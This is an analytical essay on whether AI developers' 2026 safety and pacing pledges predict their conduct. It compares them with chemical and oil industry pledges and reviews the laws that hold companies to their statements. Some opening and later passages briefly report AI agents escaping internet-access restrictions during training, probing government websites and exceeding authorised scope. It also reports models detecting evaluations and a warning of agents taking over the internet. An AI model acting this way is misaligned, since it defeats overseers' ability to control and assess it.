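Pauses that came after the essay may have had nothing to do with it. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would stop most tool-based training, testing and other use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got around restrictions on internet access during training five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its agents' behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI later shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1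 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Governments forced some delays too, so not every late release was a sign of voluntary restraint. In the two months before the employees' letter, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI also postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, Fortune reported.

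Incidents can't explain everything, since Anthropic had already written in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to set the rules. Anthropic was then worried about AI improving itself, which remained one of Amodei's two reasons in September. A change in the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders could have led to both the essays and the pretraining delay. If so, the November essay was mainly an announcement of a decision the company had already made.

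Outside evaluation also began before the pledges. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described more than a year of tests with an American government centre, which had found two new security flaws in one of OpenAI's products. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its study of Anthropic's speed began well before Amodei's promise. In August, Anthropic had backed two California bills on independent AI auditing. OpenAI endorsed them in September, on the day Governor Newsom signed them, too late to affect whether they became law.

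Anthropic's decision to give METR the right to publish is the hardest of its actions to explain without the public pledge. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. By then Amodei had ruled out editorial control in a public essay, so a veto would have been embarrassing. The White House Accord did not require Anthropic to give up a veto. The severity of incidents doesn't explain the decision either, because OpenAI had the worse incident and gave evaluators less access. Anthropic may have expected openness to impress investors before its share sale, but that would be a motive for making the promise as well as for keeping it.

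The 14-day bar is also hard to explain without Amodei's campaign, since he offers it as a demonstration of a rule he wants Congress to adopt, but it may have required little sacrifice from Anthropic. The pretraining delay is easier to explain without any public statement, because the company had a commercial reason to protect its next model from theft.

OpenAI would probably have made some agreement with evaluators even if Altman had said nothing in September. It had already run a pilot and signed the accord, and California sued it that same week over what the state said were 80 loss-of-control incidents. But Altman's promise gave people inside the company an argument for wider access. In the week he left, Balesni saw evaluators bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements, and he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already committed to employee-like access.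 He wrote that nobody had a good answer.

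## Does corporate talk predict conduct in other industries?

AI companies made most of their promises about pacing and embedded evaluators in the second half of 2026, so there has been little time to see how the companies act on them. Chemical and oil companies have made public promises about pollution for decades, and researchers have compared those promises with what the companies did.

A promise can predict a company's conduct without changing it. Suppose careful companies cut their pollution by 10% a year whatever they say in public, and careless ones cut it by 2%. If 80% of the companies that promise cuts are careful, and only 20% of the silent ones are, the companies that promise will average cuts of 8.4% a year and the silent ones 3.6%. The promises help outsiders guess which companies will cut more, but no company pollutes less because of them. Researchers call this selection, because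 the companies that choose to speak already differ from those that don't.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If careless companies make promises to protect themselves from criticism, only 20% of the companies that promise might be careful, compared with 80% of the silent ones. Even if promising adds two percentage points to a company's yearly cut, the companies that promise would average 5.6% and the silent ones 8.4%.

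### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had not expelled any member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Similarly, AI developers usually set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks and judge whether their models have reached them.

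King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the Responsible Care program cut pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

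Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, as were large firms and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. That stricter test was less able to detect a difference because few firms joined or left during the study.

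The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could probably point to real progress. But after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, non-members are a flawed comparison group, because the programme may have reduced their pollution.

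In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with selection by looking for factors that made a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but did not themselves affect how much a particular plant polluted. They used the characteristics of the firm's other plants and, in a separate analysis, whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The assumption that the other plants' characteristics do not affect this plant's pollution is debatable, since a firm that runs its other plants badly may run this one badly too.

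The same two economists found that Responsible Care did much better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, also from 2013, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they still found a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents. Companies may have kept their safety promises better because an explosion destroys their own property and injures their own staff, while people living nearby bear much of the harm from routine pollution.

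King and Lenox thought outside checks might make Responsible Care effective. The industry had begun to introduce them by 2002, when it said it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either.

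These results suggest that admitting evaluators may not by itself make AI companies behave better. A certifier may confirm that a company follows the required procedures even if those procedures don't require it to pollute less. King has since taken a more favorable view. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report as saying that his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The certification studies provide little support for that claim, at least on emissions and accidents.

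### What four oil companies said and spent

Oil companies' climate promises are closer to AI executives' calls for a slowdown, because both concern limits on the company's main business. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies said, pledged and did from 2009 to 2020. They counted how often 39 keywords appeared in annual reports. They also scored each company every year on 14 indicators of pledges and disclosure and 11 of action, giving +1 for a step towards clean energy, −1 for a step away and 0 if they found no evidence. They then examined spending, earnings and production.

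| Company | Words in annual reports | Clean energy as a share of capital spending, 2010 to September 2018 | Oil and gas output, 2009 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Climate change terms rose from 22 to 326 | Over 2% | Rose |
| Shell | "Low-carbon energy" rose from 59 mentions to 503 | 1.33% | Rose |
| Chevron | No noticeable rise | 0.22% or 0.23% | Rose |
| ExxonMobil | Some rise, but most of its reports were only summaries | 0.22% or 0.23% | Fell |

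The two companies that talked most about clean energy also spent a larger share of their money on it than the others did, so talk helped predict how the companies ranked by that share. It was a poor guide to the amounts, since even BP spent nearly 98% of its capital on other things. Talk also didn't predict production. ExxonMobil said little about moving away from oil but was the only company whose production consistently declined, which Li and colleagues attribute to the market.

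The study covers only four companies, so it can't separate the effect of talk from the effect of being European. Li and colleagues suspect that stricter climate policy in Europe influenced BP and Shell, and such policy could have increased both their talk and their spending. The figures for clean energy spending also stop in September 2018, before BP and Shell made their most ambitious pledges, so the study partly compares statements with spending that came before them.

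Li and colleagues directly compare some corporate pledges with what the companies did. Shell promised to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, and reported $0.9 billion for 2020. The researchers call this less than half of what Shell had pledged, but that is true only for the top of the range. Shell also said it would stop exploring in new areas after 2025. Its undeveloped exploration area grew by about 38,000 square kilometres in 2020, and the researchers think the deadline may have encouraged it to hurry.

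In 2020, BP promised to cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030 (Blum, 2025). By early 2025 its target was 2 million barrels a day, and that February it raised it to between 2.3 and 2.5 million, according to Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025). It had produced 2.36 million barrels a day in 2024. Terra Daily reported that BP was also cutting investment in cleaner energy by more than $5 billion a year and dropping targets for reducing emissions, though BP claimed to have cut emissions by more than expected.

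BP had scored higher on pledges than the other three companies and had been the only one with a step-by-step plan for the transition, so an outsider in 2020 would have had more reason to believe BP than its rivals. BP abandoned the plan less than halfway through the ten years it covered, withdrawing its 2030 target in 2025, before it could miss it. Anthropic similarly gave up its promise to pause while its models were still below the levels that might have required a pause.

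### Measuring vagueness in company reports

Researchers can study many more companies by using a language model to analyze their reports. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) applied ClimateBERT to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World share index. They had trained the model on about two million paragraphs about the climate from news, research abstracts and company reports.

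The model finds passages about climate commitments and actions, then classifies each as specific or non-specific. To use invented examples, "We are committed to a greener future" is non-specific, while "We will cut emissions from our factories by 30% between 2019 and 2027" is specific. The researchers' index is the number of non-specific commitments divided by the total number of commitments. A report with 20 commitments, 12 of them non-specific, would score 0.6.

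Bingler and colleagues call this a cheap talk index, but it measures vagueness. A precise promise can also be cheap talk, as with BP's production target, which had both a number and a date.

From 2017 to 2020, companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, more than other companies in the same sector and year. But over the full period from 2010 to 2020, there was no significant relationship. The researchers concluded that "cheap talkers increase emissions more", without limiting this to the later years. Vague commitments may have become a better predictor of rising emissions after 2017, perhaps because careful companies had learned to be precise by then, but one short period isn't strong evidence of that.

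Companies that publicly supported a well-known set of recommendations on climate disclosure tended to make vaguer promises, if anything. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, an earlier paper that used ClimateBERT, had also concluded that such support was mostly cheap talk. Companies that a group of large investors had singled out for pressure were less vague, with index scores four to six percentage points lower. Companies were vaguer in years when the press reported more environmental controversies about them. If bad news prompts vague promises, a company's talk may be a better sign of recent trouble than of its plans.

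Specific language is also fairly common. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), another study that used language models, found that 86.5% of the firms it examined stated climate commitments and 77.6% gave specific, verifiable information. Among firms that made no explicit commitment, 42.9% still described something specific. Some companies evidently act without promising to, so it would be a mistake to assume that a company is careless because it has made no promise.

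### When talk comes before improvement

In 2013 the management scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that "aspirational talk", in which a company announces ideals it doesn't yet live up to, can help bring about the improvement it describes. For example, an employee can quote the announcement to a reluctant manager. Mikita Balesni did something similar at OpenAI when he reminded colleagues of Altman's promise to evaluators.

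King and Lenox described several ways Responsible Care might have worked like this. The association could embarrass lagging firms by revealing their performance at meetings of chief executives. The codes covered a product's whole life, not only the factory, so they might change what managers thought they were responsible for. Firms could also teach one another cheaper ways to reduce waste. King and Lenox's results suggest that these effects were too weak to speed up members' cuts in emissions, but the accident study leaves open the possibility that they made plants safer.

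In 2017 ExxonMobil pledged to cut methane emissions by 15% and flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, by 25% by 2020, and it met both goals. But it may have chosen targets it already expected to reach, and its falling output may have helped. Economists also disagree about whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) listed two studies that found them quite effective and several that found them useless or harmful.

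The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American reactors. King and Lenox pointed out that the institute had fewer members than Responsible Care and that regulation limited competition between the institute's members. The institute could also pass its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Its success is therefore better evidence for promises backed by a regulator than for promises alone.

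Aspirational talk with no deadline is hard to disprove, because a company can always say the improvement is still to come. Responsible Care had more than a decade to reduce pollution before the second group of researchers stopped counting, which seems long enough to expect some result.

### Applying the evidence to AI

The selection problem applies to AI too. Anthropic's leaders may warn about danger more than their rivals do because they were already more worried. If so, the company's more cautious conduct doesn't show that the warnings changed anything. Selection could also have the opposite effect, as in the chemical industry, if a company talks about safety because it has had a serious incident.

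If AI companies behave like chemical companies, they will keep promises more reliably when breaking them would hurt the company itself. A developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of a model, but less reason to slow down for the sake of people who will never be its customers, particularly if a rival won't slow down. This is an analogy with one industry, but it suggests judging promises about security separately from promises about speed.

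These studies tested programmes, targets and written commitments, so they are less relevant to warnings. The AI industry is also too small for the statistical methods that researchers used to study the chemical industry. Only 12 AI developers had published a safety framework by late 2025, whereas King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 firms. With so few companies, research on AI will be more like the oil study, in which other differences between the companies could explain the results.

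AI also has no agreed measure comparable to tonnes of emissions. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) could build an "Emissions-to-Talk Index" with 13,410 observations because climate researchers have figures for both emissions and talk. A count of dangerous AI incidents would depend on how hard each company looked for them, so a company with better monitoring might appear more dangerous. The share of computing power used for safety would depend on what each company called safety. The scores for the White House commitments avoid these problems only by counting what companies have published.

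King and Lenox considered chemicals one of the most closely measured industries and thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. Their emissions data began in 1987, two years before Responsible Care, so they could check whether members were already improving faster than other companies before the program began. METR's November 2026 estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving could become a similar baseline for Anthropic. To compare companies that promise to slow down with companies that don't, researchers would need the same measurement for Anthropic's rivals.

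## What makes a company answer for its words?

Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care risked little by falling short of its codes, and no law enforced the promises AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024. Since then, several legislatures have passed laws that can penalize AI developers for what they publish. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, so it can owe investors money if it misleads them. Employees and customers can also punish a company for breaking a promise, and sometimes for keeping one.

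| Law | Who can act | What triggers action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission (FTC); states under their own laws | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| US securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Fines; compensation for investors' losses |
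| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework; false statements about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breaching the Act's duties for general-purpose AI | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Failing to make required reports; false statements | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

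### Misleading customers

The FTC can act against a deceptive claim even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. It has used this power against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2024, for example, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its advertising for a "robot lawyer". That case didn't involve a promise about safety.

Facebook's case is a closer precedent for broken promises. The company had told users they could control who saw their information, and the FTC said this wasn't true. Facebook accepted an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that order. The FTC could use the same approach against an AI developer that claimed to test every model before release but didn't.

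A promise to slow down would be harder to enforce this way, because the FTC would need to argue that the promise affected customers' choices. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The FTC was investigating OpenAI in 2023, but its completed cases about AI claims have mainly involved much smaller companies.

### What Anthropic told investors

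Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to describe its business and risks in a registration statement. Investors can sue over a serious falsehood or misleading omission in it, generally without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Congress protected some corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. Investors suing over a misleading statement in an executive's essay or interview usually have to prove that the executive knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be careful in its filing than Amodei had in his essays.

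Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is 335 pages long. Risks take up 93 of those pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies public offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Listing a risk also makes it harder for investors to accuse a company of hiding it.

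The table compares the filing with Amodei's public statements in 2026. The entry on slowing down comes from thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the entry on releases comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | Autonomous misbehaviour could in extreme cases "threaten humanity itself" (June) | Advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards |
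| Loss of control | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months (September) | AI systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention" |
| Slowing down | Anthropic will pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" (November) | The whole industry has to slow down together |
| Releasing models | Anthropic will first have confidence that its systems are safe (November) | Releases depend on judgement calls, and safeguards may prove inadequate |

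Anthropic evidently disclosed the worst dangers to investors, along with weaknesses in its tests. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* quotes a September draft in which Anthropic wrote that models may detect when it is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic also told investors that it might discover some capabilities only after releasing a model, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

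The filing's tone is quite different, though. It describes in general terms a risk that Amodei's warning about the internet had attached a date to. Anthropic also tends to end its descriptions of danger with the harm to its own business. thezvi complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

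The form of the document partly explains this. The State of AI, a commentary site, had predicted in September that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in more conventional language, because securities law treats losing money as the worst outcome for an investor. It also noted that if a company underplayed the danger, one of its own senior researchers might publicly contradict the filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

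The two accounts differ most on slowing down. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let in embedded evaluators but won't slow development unilaterally. It also claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

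Both could be true, because a company can hold back a model it thinks is unsafe without trying to slow its overall progress. But someone who heard only the speech would expect much more restraint than someone who read only the filing. The speech would also be hard to enforce, because it contains no date or test and Anthropic decides when it is confident enough. American courts often dismiss such general statements as "puffery", too vague for an investor to rely on.

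Public shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic keep its promises either. The founders control 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). For the same reason, shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic move faster. thezvi thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

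Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This allows them to choose a costly delay but doesn't require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests. Someone harmed by a model would need a different legal claim.

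Investors have had little time to test the filing in court. The SEC has punished false claims about AI, but in very different circumstances. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't.

### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes safety frameworks legally enforceable in California. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework and follow it. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

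The law leaves the most important choices to the company. The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, but the company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. A company may therefore break the law by missing a demanding target in its own framework, even though it could have complied by writing a lax framework and following it. The company also doesn't have to persuade anyone that a change to its framework is wise. Zhu's *Silent Revision* found that companies' accounts of their changes were no more complete after the law took effect.

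SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. The ban covers more than frameworks, so it could apply to an interview or essay. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption may protect an executive who honestly overestimates her company's safeguards, but it doesn't protect one who says the company ran a test when she knows it didn't.

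The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. In the earlier signalling example, a promise separated careful firms from careless ones only if careless firms expected to lose more by breaking it than they gained by making it. A fine of this size probably isn't a large enough loss by itself, though a lawsuit could also expose a company's records and damage its reputation. California's November suit against OpenAI shows that the state will take a frontier developer to court, but a case about loss-of-control incidents may not depend on what the company promised.

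The EU can impose much larger fines. A fine of three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the AI Act applies either way. The Code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's duties. For the most capable models, signatories must write a framework, assess each model against it and report to the EU's AI Office. They still propose their own limits on acceptable risk, but the Office can question those limits and demand information that the public never sees. The European Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026.

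New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could help outsiders tell whether a company has followed its framework, something they often can't do under the other laws. The chemical industry's experience with certification is a reason to be cautious about how much audits will help.

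### Recruits, resignations and whistleblowers

Amodei believes that competition for staff makes rivals safer. In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He claimed that once a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

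This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, and a rival has reason to listen to someone it tried to hire. But Amodei gave no example of a rival that changed its conduct, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is limited and indirect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's, which fits Amodei's account, but the British government was also pressing companies for safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Six more companies published frameworks in February 2025, and the Seoul deadline explains that timing much better than recruitment does. To test Amodei's claim, researchers could ask rivals' recruiters which practices candidates had mentioned, then check whether those companies adopted them.

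There is better evidence that staff can change how a company treats its own critics. In May 2024, after Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, the company dropped the requirement and freed most former employees from it. This made it easier for people to speak about safety, but it didn't change how OpenAI trained or released models. Staff pressure can also weaken oversight, as it did when OpenAI's employees helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman.

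Resignations attract attention, but it is hard to show that they change what companies do. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Three days later, Amodei called for a slower pace. The resignation may have influenced him, but the reasons he gave in the essay are enough to explain the call.

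SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It forbids companies to punish them for reporting a substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Outside evaluators and journalists aren't on the law's list of protected recipients, so the law may offer little help to employees like the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, two of whom attributed their dismissal to their contact with evaluators.

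Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, its employees may also notice when it misleads investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee who reports that a company never ran the tests it described could therefore earn a large reward, if the false description mattered to investors.

### Customers, investors and insurers

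In the documented cases, customers mostly push for fewer restrictions, though they could also refuse to buy from a company that breaks its safety promises. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, reproduced by thezvi, Amodei said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate research, and that competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser limits. This is his own account, but he seems to have little reason to invent a weakness in his company's product.

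Anthropic also clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over agreements on military use (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Amodei told Calvin that the company's public stance in February could have seriously damaged its future. If he was right, this is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes risk losing an important customer to keep to a stated position.

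Investors did not seem put off by the 93 pages of risks, as Anthropic's shares rose more than 34% on their first day of trading. The rise is little evidence of how investors would respond to a broken safety promise, since they may have expected the company to keep its promises or may not have cared about them.

Anthropic's contracts could come to influence it more than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal reported that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. Anthropic warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default. It would still owe this money if it delayed a new model for a long time, so its contracts with suppliers bind it much more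 tightly than its statements about pacing do.

Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Anthropic told investors that people might sue it over harm from its models and that its insurance might not be adequate. This is evidence that some risks are hard to insure, but there is no documented case of an insurer making a frontier developer change its safety practices.

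### Promising less to avoid being sued

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise may promise less. Calvin accused Anthropic of something similar, saying it was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He said the new document contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Anthropic lists the two documents together on its website, and in the July 2026 version of the scaling policy it still calls the policy "our voluntary framework". Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

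A company that writes two documents can make ambitious promises in one and accept narrower legal duties in the other. But SB 53's ban on false statements could still apply to what the company says about its voluntary policy. And while some promises moved out of the enforceable document, Anthropic's promises about security audits moved into it.

In the earlier signalling example, a precise promise left a careful firm with 8.5 on average, after penalties for accidental breaches. A promise too vague to break carries no penalty, so the firm would prefer it if outsiders rewarded it with 9. But careless firms could also make that promise without risking a penalty. If outsiders realised this, they would again put the probability that the firm was careful at 0.3, and the promise would earn the firm only 3. Liability therefore encourages vagueness mainly when outsiders give vague promises too much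 credit.

Companies' recent revisions fit this explanation but don't prove it. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after California made frameworks enforceable, and xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonest answers in June 2026. But both companies had weakened promises before the law took effect, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its change. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare promises the law covers with similar ones it doesn't.

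Liability may also discourage warnings. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran. An executive's past warnings could help the groups prove that a company knew of the danger. Anthropic also told investors that its positions on safety might provoke "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). For either reason, a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a chief executive to say less.

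Securities law partly counteracts this, because a company that hides a serious risk from investors can also be sued. The law gives companies a reason to describe dangers at length but promise little about preventing them, which is roughly what Anthropic did in its filing. Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum requirements, such as which tests a company must run before release. A company couldn't escape those requirements by rewriting its framework.

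## How can an outsider tell a signal from a commitment?

A signal gives outsiders information about a company, while a commitment makes the company more likely to act in a certain way later. A statement or an act can be one without being the other. A company that has delayed a model at great expense may have shown that it is careful, but it is still free to rush the next one. A law requiring every company to test its models commits them all, but outsiders still can't tell which of them would have tested anyway.

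### Seven questions to ask

*Does the statement name an act and a date?* If it doesn't, nobody can show that the company failed to do what it said. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That names an act, but not a date or the evidence that would change his mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei hadn't explained why he thought he would notice in time. A company can also pass this test by promising something it has nearly finished.

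*Can outsiders see whether the company kept its promise?* A company loses little by breaking a promise if nobody finds out. It can appear to pass this test by disclosing only what is easy to disclose, for instance by publishing a safety framework without reporting whether its staff follow it.

*What would the company lose by breaking its promise?* The company has a selfish reason to keep its promise only if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. It can avoid the loss by withdrawing the promise shortly before it is due, or by putting its ambitious promises in a document that no law covers.

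*Would the action be harder for an insincere company than for a sincere one?* If not, both kinds of company will do it, and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei made a similar point on 25 November when he accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". A company can game this test by presenting a commercially useful step as a sacrifice, or by giving up something that a careless rival could give up just as easily.

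One test of a commitment is who can change it and whether they must disclose the changes. If a company can rewrite a promise alone, the promise may last only as long as it suits the company. Even a company that must announce changes can easily get around that duty by publishing a long account of the revision that omits the terms it weakened.

An executive's statement changes what a company does only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. The usual way to make a signal look like a commitment is to announce a decision already made. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, five months before Amodei first called for a slower pace, so his call can't explain those transfers.

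An outsider can check whether the commitment depends on what rivals do. A careful company can have an honest reason for such a condition, since pausing alone may hand its lead to someone worse. But a company can also pick a condition it expects rivals never to meet, or reserve the right to decide whether they have met it.

### Four statements compared

The table applies the questions to the one-sentence extinction statement, the pause Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Altman's pledge to admit evaluators, and the six-week delay. A question mark means the answer is doubtful.

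| Question | Extinction statement (2023) | Promise to pause (2023) | Pledge on evaluators (2026) | Six-week delay (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act and date? | Neither | An act and a trigger, no date | An act, no date | Both |
| Can outsiders see it? | Nothing to see | Releases, but not training | Mostly | Hardly, unless METR reports on it (?) |
| Cost of breaking it? | None | Reputation; a fine from 2026 (?) | Embarrassment | Reputation; lawsuits by investors (?) |
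| More expensive if insincere? | Slightly (?) | Yes, if an outsider judged the trigger | Yes for full access, much less for narrow access | Unclear (?) |
| Who can change it? | Any signatory can change his mind without notice | Anthropic, which published new versions | OpenAI, without notice | Anthropic |
| Would have happened anyway? | No act to judge | Some safeguards would not (?); no pause fell due | Some access would, wider access would not (?) | Unknown (?) |
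| Depends on rivals? | No | Only in an emergency | No, though it answered a rival's pledge | No |

Signing the extinction statement required no direct sacrifice, but it could make regulation more likely, and a careless company has more to fear from regulation. This is why the table uses the word "slightly". Meta's leaders didn't sign, which fits this reasoning, but LeCun openly dismissed the danger as nonsense, so a missing signature may reflect honest disbelief rather than fear of regulation.

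Anthropic might have faced a fine under California's SB 53 for breaking its promise to pause, but this is doubtful because it wrote a separate framework to comply with that law. Mowshowitz described this as one submission for the law and another "for real". Anthropic also withdrew the promise soon after the law took effect. Tech Trenches complained in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* that the company had replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that documents it.

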